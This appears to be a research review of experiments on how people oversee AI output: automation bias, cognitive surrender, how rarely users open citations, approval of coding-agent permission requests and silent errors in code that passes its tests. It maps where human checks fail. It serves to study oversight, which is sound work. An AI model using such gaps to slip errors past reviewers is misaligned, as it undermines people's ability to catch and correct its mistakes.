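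The evidence from the biographies on the effect of explanations is fairly thin. Zhang and colleagues found a significant interaction between difficulty and explanations for agreement with the AI, but not for choosing the correct profession. Some people would also have picked the wrong profession without help, particularly on ambiguous biographies, so the AI did not cause part of the rise in agreement. Participants first judged some biographies alone, and compared with that baseline, the AI increased agreement with wrong answers at every level of difficulty. The increase did not differ significantly between people who saw explanations and people who didn't.

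Participants may not have noticed any of this. In an optional survey at the end, 91 of them rated how much they had thought about the AI's prediction in each case where it was wrong. Their ratings did not vary significantly with difficulty.

### Whether people withhold what they cannot check

Participants in the maze and biography experiments had to give an answer, whereas overseers can often withhold.

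*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline any question by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank. Some participants worked alone and others had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model would almost always get wrong.

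In the first four studies (1a to 3), participants decided for each question whether to ask the AI. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
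| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI available, people almost never declined to answer, and they were much more confident. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although those with the AI got only 10% of the answers right. It made little difference whether people had asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen.

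Payment helped a little. Participants with access to the AI asked for its advice less often when money was at stake (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, down from 5.3) and gave more correct answers. In Studies 3 and 4, payment also raised the share of questions they declined by about 6 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that access to the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of weakening in any of the three studies. But people who had the AI and stood to lose money still declined far less often than unpaid people without it.

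Since a wrong answer cost as much as a correct one earned, participants should have declined any question they were less than 50% likely to get right. Based on the figures in the table, paid participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question with the AI and about 1 cent without it, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

The fall in declined answers could still be sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and anyone who believes that AI models usually know about films has a good reason to accept the answer. That belief is reasonable, since stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered correctly when the researchers tried the questions on them, except on the hardest one. Participants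 may have been quite willing to withhold doubtful claims but underestimated how likely these were to be false.

The effect of payment is some evidence against this more charitable reading. Payment gave participants no new information about the AI, yet it led them to consult it less and to decline more often. So at least some of them probably had doubts that they ignored when nothing was at stake. Payment may instead have led them to look up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But if that were common, payment should also have improved the answers of people without the AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it did not.

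The experiments don't compare easy claims with hard ones, because every question was hard. The group without the AI is also an imperfect baseline for how often people withhold an answer. Its members had no AI claim to accept or reject, so "I don't know" meant only that they had no answer of their own. The experiments do show that people don't reliably withhold an answer when an AI gives them one they can't easily verify. Withholding carried no penalty, took no effort and was the best choice on average, but people with the AI did so on only 1% to 8% of the questions.

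### Advertisements and audits

Research on advertising shows that people don't accept every claim they can't check. Economists divide advertising claims into three types. Buyers can verify a search claim, such as a price, before they buy. They can verify an experience claim, such as how a coffee tastes, only by using the product. Credence claims are hard to verify even after use. For example, someone who takes a vitamin all winter and stays healthy can't tell whether the vitamin was responsible.

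A seller can lie more safely when buyers are unlikely to find out, so sensible buyers should be more sceptical of claims that are harder to verify. *Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims* (Ford, Smith and Swasy, 1990) tested this in an experiment with adult consumers. As predicted, participants doubted experience claims, which buyers can check only after using the product, more than search claims, which they can check before buying. They also doubted subjective claims more than objective ones. However, the experiment found no support for the prediction that people would doubt credence claims, which are hard to check even after use, more than experience claims.

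The experiment shows that people can trust a claim less because it is hard to check, without checking it. This is close to withholding, and it counts against the view that people generally under-scrutinize hard claims. But doubt did not increase further for claims that buyers can never verify, where the theory predicts it should be greatest. Advertising also makes such doubt more likely, since everyone knows that the advertiser wants to sell something. With a chatbot, users see no equally obvious motive to mislead them, so they may not discount hard-to-check claims in the same way. And the experiment measured scepticism, which may not affect what people buy.

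Auditors are a useful comparison because checking is their job. Some of the figures they check are estimates that depend on assumptions about the future, such as the value of an asset that nobody has recently bought or sold. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they handle such estimates. The rules allow several approaches, but the auditors overwhelmingly chose to check management's own estimate. They verified its elements one at a time and did not critically analyse the estimate as a whole. As a result, they relied too much on management's process and sometimes failed to notice that an estimate conflicted with other data from the company or with conditions outside it.

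These auditors replaced the hard claim with a series of easier ones and checked those. The planner would be doing the same if they opened every link in the chatbot's summary of the research, confirmed that each study existed and that the chatbot had described it accurately, and then put the conclusion in the memo. If the chatbot had left out most of the studies that contradicted the conclusion, none of those checks would reveal it, but a log of the planner's clicks would still look thorough. Records of what people open or look up can therefore make hard claims seem much better checked than they are.

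The researchers blame auditing standards and company policies that emphasise verifying management's model, and the division of work between auditors and specialists. Regulators' inspections reinforce these habits. The interviews do not suggest that the auditors were lazy, and an experiment is consistent with that. *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) describes an intervention that made auditors better at identifying unreasonable estimates. Further analyses indicate that it worked by changing how the auditors thought, not by making them work harder. But interviews can't show how many bad estimates auditors let through, or whether they do worse on complex estimates than on simple figures.

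### The experiment that is missing

People probably check hard claims less. The volunteers on X left them unrated more often, and the participants in the maze studies behaved as if they were weighing the effort of a check against its reward. The evidence that people also accept hard claims too readily is less conclusive. They clearly accept more wrong answers when checking is difficult, and they rarely withhold an AI's answer even when they can. But accepting a wrong answer is not always a mistake, and none of these studies shows that people could have followed a better policy for hard claims in particular.

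The main obstacle to isolating the effect of difficulty is that claims that are hard to check usually differ from easy ones in other ways. On X, the hard claims were more believable. The hard biographies were hard because a wrong answer looked plausible. The second maze study came closest to varying only the difficulty of checking, by comparing highlighted routes with written directions on mazes of the same size. But a highlighted route that visibly runs through a wall also makes the wrong exit look wrong, and participants could not decline to answer.

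A better experiment would give everyone the same AI answers and change only the links. For a random half of the claims, the link would open at the relevant sentence, and for the rest it would open at the first page of a 200-page report. The wording, error rate and stakes would be the same for both halves. Participants could use each claim or leave it out, and the researchers would record what they opened and how long they searched. Participants would know the AI's error rate in advance, so that nobody could accept a claim merely because they had overestimated the AI.

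If searching the long report is as little worth the effort as skimming abstracts, the planner's example suggests testing error rates of 10% and 20%, because the best response to a hard-to-check claim is to accept it at 10% and leave it out at 20%. People who still accept these claims at 20% would be under-scrutinizing them, while people who switch to leaving them out would not, even though both groups might open the same links.

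## How trust in the source changes what people check

In practice, nobody tells overseers how often an AI is wrong, so they rely on how much they trust the source. Under the single-claim rule, the more they trust it, the safer it seems to accept a claim unchecked and the less worthwhile a check seems. This is sensible if the source deserves the trust, but overseers can trust a source too much, or wrongly extend trust learned on one kind of claim to another.

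### Complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automation. They distinguish automation complacency, the neglect of monitoring described earlier, from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice over other evidence. A pilot shows automation bias by shutting down a healthy engine because a fire warning goes off, even though the other instruments look normal. A pilot who fails to act on a real fire because no warning went off also shows it.

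Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and both get worse when other tasks compete for attention. In a flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants monitored an automated engine system. They caught almost all of its failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed many when they also had to steer and manage fuel by hand. The manual tasks suffered immediately if neglected, while the automated system usually ran fine unattended. Under the single-claim rule, a second task makes a check harder to justify, because every look at the engine display takes time from something else.

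Some of this is a reasonable way to divide attention, but Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in and follow the wrong advice. A planner who opens the ministry report while answering emails could miss a misquotation in the same way.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by showing everyone the same error and changing only who supposedly made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair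 grade was 2. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had. All the teachers then gave their own grade.

In the harsh version, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair grade when the 5 was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap between the two groups was 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

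The checklist made the fair grade easy to work out, so difficulty cannot explain why the AI label mattered. But the label explains only a small part of the teachers' failure to correct the grade. When the grade carried a colleague's name, they left almost half of the three-point error in place, and the AI label left about another tenth of the error uncorrected. Most teachers seem to have stayed close to whatever number they saw first.

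The reason the label mattered only for harsh grades is less clear. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The paper's evidence for this is inconsistent. Its statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a colleague, but it also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability lower in both versions. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

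The extra deference to the AI was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. That would be worrying, since these people are likely to adopt AI first, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the differences between the groups could be chance. It is clearer that the teachers didn't think of themselves as trusting AI. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Asking overseers whether they trust an AI may therefore reveal little about which of its errors they will let through.

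### Cognitive surrender

Those teachers saw the AI's grade whether they wanted it or not. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments in which participants chose whether to consult a chatbot while solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking an answer like this takes a few seconds.

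Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and confidently state the tempting wrong one on the rest. In the first study, with 359 people, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

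The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people. People without it also got more than half of their answers wrong, and many of those were probably the same tempting answer the chatbot gave. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If it affected only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points, which is still a large drop given that the errors take seconds to check.

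People with the chatbot also did slightly better overall, solving about 51% of the puzzles, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Consulting it was therefore reasonable, but skipping the check afterwards was harder to justify. Their confidence rose from 65 to 77 out of 100, much more than their accuracy did. Marcoccia and colleagues found an even larger rise in confidence on their film questions, although the AI made people's answers worse.

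In another study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted its right answers slightly more often. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just trusting the chatbot less. Because the payment and the feedback came together, we can't tell which helped.

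Participants followed wrong advice 72% of the time with a 30-second time limit and 75% without it, and they consulted the chatbot slightly less often with the limit. Research on competing tasks might suggest a different effect, but a countdown differs from a second task because it also leaves less time to ask for advice.

Participants who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so the experiment may have influenced their replies. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found a similar association in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with AI (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their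 own ability reported more. But people may be confident in AI mainly on routine tasks, which need less thought anyway. The survey also relied on workers' own accounts of how hard they had thought.

### How people learn from an advisor's record

An overseer who starts out trusting an AI too much could still learn from its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by varying how often an AI advisor was right. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant,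 and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded the participant.

Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Experiment 3 assigned this feedback at random and made the final test harder for the advisor by having it argue for a wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

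| Experiment | Feedback | Won over, advisor always right before | Won over, right half the time | Won over, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's accuracy made no significant difference to how often people followed its advice, even though participants in Experiment 2 rated the always-right advisor as making fewer errors than the other two.

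Feedback helped participants a lot, though less than it could have. In Experiment 1, 61% of people still adopted the answer of an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four. They were unsure about the final question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Still, with only two options, they had good reason to choose the one the advisor didn't. Participants also couldn't tell why the advisor had been wrong, and thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes or been instructed to mislead them.

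In Experiment 3, feedback reduced acceptance of the advisor's false final answer from 48% to 21% when the advisor had always been wrong before, but increased it from 38% to 67% when the advisor had always been right. Most people who had seen the advisor proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. A source's record helps people judge its next claim, but they can't tell from the record whether that claim is an exception.

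Trust in the advisor also seems to start high. In Experiment 4, the AI advisor won 83% of the first disagreements, before it had any record, while human advisors won 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust AI from the outset and lose that trust only when they see evidence of errors. But the AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and contained much more mathematics, so better arguments may explain the difference. The Greek grading experiment better isolates the effect of the source, because the grade and the student's work were the same under both labels.

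Participants' own knowledge helped them resist false answers. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the advisor's record could not explain the result. When participants were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about as persuasive arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the right answer. So people were worst at recognising a false claim when they knew least about the question, which is also when they are most likely to ask an AI. Participants could not look anything up, so these experiments show what people accept rather than what they would check.

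### When people trust AI too little

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. One likely reason for the difference is that these participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

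Professionals also sometimes give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly for this reason.

Overseers can trust an AI too little and check too little at the same time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too weakly to the AI's predictions but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Suppose the planner thinks a claim is probably false, and the chatbot says with great confidence that it is true. The planner might then do less research than usual, yet shift their belief only halfway towards the chatbot's answer.

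Algorithm aversion offers some protection, but only against errors that people notice. The planner will probably find out if the chatbot misquotes the ministry report, and may then doubt everything else it says, including true claims. But accurate quotations give the planner no reason to suspect that the summary of the research is wrong. An AI whose errors are easy to find can therefore lose more trust than one that makes more errors where nobody checks.

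### What an overseer learns from checking only easy claims

Suppose the chatbot gives the planner 100 easy claims, 2 of which are wrong, and 100 hard claims, 18 of which are wrong. The planner checks all of the easy claims and none of the hard ones, and finds both errors in the easy claims. The planner has seen an error rate of 2%, but the true rate across all 200 claims is 10%. Checking another thousand easy claims would give a more precise estimate of the error rate for easy claims, but it would not reveal the 18% rate among the hard ones.

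This can lead the planner to make a bad decision about hard claims. In the earlier example, accepting a claim unchecked gains 20 minutes if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. If 2% of hard claims were wrong, accepting them unchecked would gain an average of 17.6 minutes per claim. At the real rate of 18%, it loses an average of 1.6 minutes per claim, so the planner should leave them out.

Even if the planner knew the true overall rate was 10%, they would still accept the hard claims and lose time on them, because accepting a claim unchecked would appear to gain 8 minutes. They need a separate estimate for hard claims, which they can't get without checking some.

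Each check that finds no error also makes the next one look less worthwhile. Suppose the planner starts with an estimated error rate of 10%, held about as firmly as if they had already checked ten claims and found one wrong. After n more checks that find no errors, the estimate falls to 1/(10 + n). With the earlier figures, opening a link is worth the effort only while the estimate is above about 2.2%, so the planner stops after 36 such checks in a row. If 2% of easy claims are wrong, the planner has about a one in two chance of starting with a run like this.

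The planner is right to stop checking the easy claims, since at 2% the checks are not quite worth doing. But these checks were the planner's only source of information about the chatbot.

The planner may stop even sooner if they also count unchecked claims as evidence that the chatbot is reliable. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates users who learn in roughly this way and give an answer they accept without checking 0.3 times the weight of a checked one. At that weight, if the planner accepts one hard claim for every easy one they check, and no errors come to light, they will stop after 27 checks instead of 36.

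Zerhoudi's simulated users learn how far to trust answers separately by topic and by whether a person or an AI wrote them. Their trust ends up closer to the true error rates than the trust of users who never learn. Separate records would help a planner whose chatbot was good on traffic law and bad on medicine, but not if the errors within a topic were concentrated in claims that were hard to check. The simulation does not test that case because it sets error rates by topic and author.

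Rowe argues in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* that as models improve, students who check everything find fewer errors, because the remaining ones are those they can't catch. They trust the AI more each time a check finds nothing, and because checking is tiring and rarely rewarded, they gradually stop. Rowe offers no data, and part of this loss of caution would be justified, since better models deserve more trust. But it is a mistake to extend that trust to claims the students were never able to check.

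It is uncertain whether people make this mistake. The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that a good record makes people more willing to accept a false claim and that people learn little about an advisor without feedback. But the researchers did not test whether a record on easy claims affects trust in hard ones. Some people may treat easy and hard claims differently without being told to. In the advertising experiment by Ford and colleagues, consumers were more sceptical of claims they could not check before buying. A planner who was similarly sceptical would not apply the 2% to the research claim.

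### Approving an agent's actions

People who supervise coding agents regularly trust them to act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and a later post reported the 97% mentioned earlier. Rejections therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of commands that required permission may have changed.

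A high approval rate alone is almost no evidence of how carefully people review. Suppose one command in 200 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejected only the dangerous commands would approve 99.5%, and one who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. Both rates are higher than the 97% that Anthropic reports. Some real rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, such as when a user changes their mind.

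The 97% also covers only the requests that users still see. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The remaining requests may be less routine than average, which would make the 97% more worrying, but the users who still see them may also be more cautious.

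Users are much more critical of the agent's plans than of its shell commands, rejecting 39% of the plans. Both come from the same agent, so general trust in it can't explain the difference. Plans are written in ordinary language and are easier to judge. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want the job done another way.

To test carelessness more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Participants in the permission experiment described earlier rejected about 60% of overreaching actions, so the result depends heavily on the setting. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals. They were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less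 reason to read each request than a developer working on a live database.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The drop could mean that each harmless request made the next one seem safer, but tiredness or impatience to finish would produce the same pattern. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, so the testers who saw it late may also have differed from the others.

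Over months of use, people hand over more control. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study's text in The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

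The Decoder gives less weight to the rise in interruptions, and there are other reasons for caution. An agent that doesn't have to stop for permission can probably do more in each turn, so the number of interruptions per action may have stayed the same or fallen. People who dislike the agent's work are also likely to stop using it, so the users who stay long enough to become experienced would be the more trusting ones.

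Watching an agent also catches only errors that are visible while it is running. An experienced user may see it editing the wrong folder and stop it within seconds, but is unlikely to notice a silent error in the code it has just written.

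## What people rely on instead of checking

When fully checking an output takes too much effort, people usually judge it by something easier to check that tends to go with being right. Psychologists call this substitution. A programmer may go by whether the tests passed, and a planner by whether the chatbot cited a source, explained its answer or sounded sure.

Substitution can be sensible. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's hard claims are wrong, so the planner does best to leave them all out, and that the chatbot gives a detailed explanation with 90% of its true hard claims but only 60% of its false ones. Then 14% of the explained claims are wrong, which is below the one in six at which accepting stops being worthwhile. By accepting the explained claims and leaving out the rest, the planner gains an average of 2.4 minutes per hard claim for almost no effort.

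Now suppose the chatbot explains 80% of its false claims. An explanation still makes a claim more likely to be true, but 18% of the explained claims are wrong, and accepting them loses an average of 1.6 minutes per hard claim. So a signal can be informative but too weak to act on. Overseers rarely know these percentages, which can get worse if training on human ratings teaches a model to produce the signal whether or not the claim is true.

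### Passed tests

Passing a test is good evidence that code works if faulty code would probably have failed it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what programmers do when the tests are weaker than that. In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. For two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. For another two, it wrote code that had a silent error but passed the checks participants had to run before submitting. For the other two, the code visibly failed those checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

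Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One of the tasks, on billing, shows why many of their checks failed. The code had to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges, but the agent's code also ignored refunds. If a member pays 50 and gets 50 back, the total should be zero. The faulty code returns 50, so anyone who tries this case will see the error. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and neither might a test with a cancelled charge, because the code handles those correctly. All of these checks take about the same effort, but their chances of catching the error range from almost 0 to almost 1.

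Nine of the 12 people who had a silent error in the billing task fixed it. Only one in 12 fixed the error in a scheduling task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. To find that error, participants had to try a class that started exactly when another ended, which probably comes to mind less readily than trying a refund.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they did only a generic check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 cases they examined something specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the error. Participants misread the evidence in five of these cases and recognised the error but failed to repair it in four, which left 26 repairs. Two more repairs came from reading and editing the code directly. Most of the failures therefore happened because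 people did not think of the right test, so telling them to check more would not necessarily have helped.

Some of the confidence may have been reasonable. In everyday work, most code that passes its tests is probably fine, and participants didn't know that in this study half of the code that passed at the first attempt was wrong. They also had little at stake, as one of them said. Low stakes would explain why people stopped checking, but not why they were confident, because someone who decides that a thorough check isn't worth the effort should still report being unsure.

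Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the other three. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28%, although practice may explain part of the improvement. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of them were specific to the task. Average confidence on tasks with silent errors barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so it matched the quality of their work better in the second round only because the work had improved.

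People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed a silent error. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the error and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. However, people gave these ratings afterwards, and finding an error may itself make a check feel thorough.

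Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that visible failures briefly renew people's attention, though they note that the second group had only six people. Another reason to doubt this explanation is that participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent errors. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9%. Chance or differences between the six people and the others probably account for some of the drop.

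### Explanations and evidence

An overseer can judge an AI's written explanation without looking at the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people look at the evidence less when they are given an explanation. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites with the help of an AI that was right about half of them. Participants saw the AI's verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage.

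When participants saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% when they saw one. However, they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation.

| | Opened all the evidence | Used the AI's verdict when right | Used the AI's verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
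| Explanation of the certainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

In this experiment, people checked less without accepting too much. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so participants who read them had less to gain from opening the documents. Participants could also withhold judgment by saying that the claim needed more research instead of using the AI's verdict. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on acceptance, and the researchers had told participants to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable.

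The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of quality. One wrote that actual numbers and data usually persuaded them to side with the AI. Statistics can make a document easier to check, but these participants could not find out where the numbers came from.

In an experiment with 308 people reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones when there were no links to sources. The questions were factual ones that most people had got wrong in a pilot, and ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer and another for the wrong one. Agreement rose from 67% to 78% for right answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones.

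The two experiments probably had different results because participants in one could more easily compare the explanation with something else. In the fact-checking study, the evidence was one click away and nearly everyone read some of it. Participants in the other study either had to open external websites or had no links at all, and they could not decline to answer. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues probably worked for a similar reason.

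An AI's explanation can also contain evidence that its answer is wrong. The AI answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. They therefore usually missed or ignored the contradiction, even though the researchers expected that most people could notice it.

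Finding no contradiction in an explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a careful reader who finds none should lower the probability of an error only from 50% to 43%.

### Citations

A citation is useful to readers who open it. It may also reassure readers who don't, because human writers have a reason to quote a source correctly if someone could look it up, though that reason is much weaker if hardly anyone does.

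The best evidence from everyday use is the Pew Research Center data described earlier, in which people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same records, which cover about 69,000 distinct searches from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to those without, and they were more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the search and individual users' habits, but the study was observational, and summaries may appear more often on questions that need no further reading. The researchers also reconstructed the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so the 1% figure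 would miss some clicks if Google had changed the cited links by then.

People open sources more often in experiments. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and gave about two thirds of them answers with citations. Participants checked a citation on 193 of 1,976 such answers (9.8%). In the study with the question about Brazil, people clicked a source for 22% to 28% of the answers that had one. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could.

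| Study | Setting | Sources opened |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary |
| Ding and colleagues | Participants' own questions to a chatbot | 10% of answers with citations |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Difficult factual questions, with external links | 22–28% of answers with sources |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Difficult medical questions, with links and a search panel beside the answer | 56% of answers, when the AI's uncertainty was not shown |

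These percentages measure slightly different things, but they vary too widely for that to be the main reason. People probably open more sources when judging the answer is their whole task and the interface puts the means of checking in front of them, neither of which is true of everyday use. Even in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), where 12 students were asked to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, the click rate stayed below 25% for every system. Some chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed alongside their survey said that clicking through to a source can feel like too much effort.

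In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without any, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Citations that the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions also raised trust, though by less than relevant ones. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

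Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI-written search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones. The chatbot study had a different result, perhaps because of how the bad links looked. An invented link can look normal until someone opens it, but participants in the chatbot study saw the web address when they moved the mouse over a citation, and could tell that a random one had nothing to do with their question.

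People who trust results more do not necessarily accept more false claims. The links in Li and Aral's experiment also led people to click more and spend longer on the results. Genuine sources can improve judgement. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding real and mostly accurate sources to answers without explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73%.

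Most of that benefit seems to have gone to the people who opened the sources. When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right answer 19.5% of the time if they had no sources, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't click, and 37.0% if they clicked. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, but they still got most of these questions wrong.

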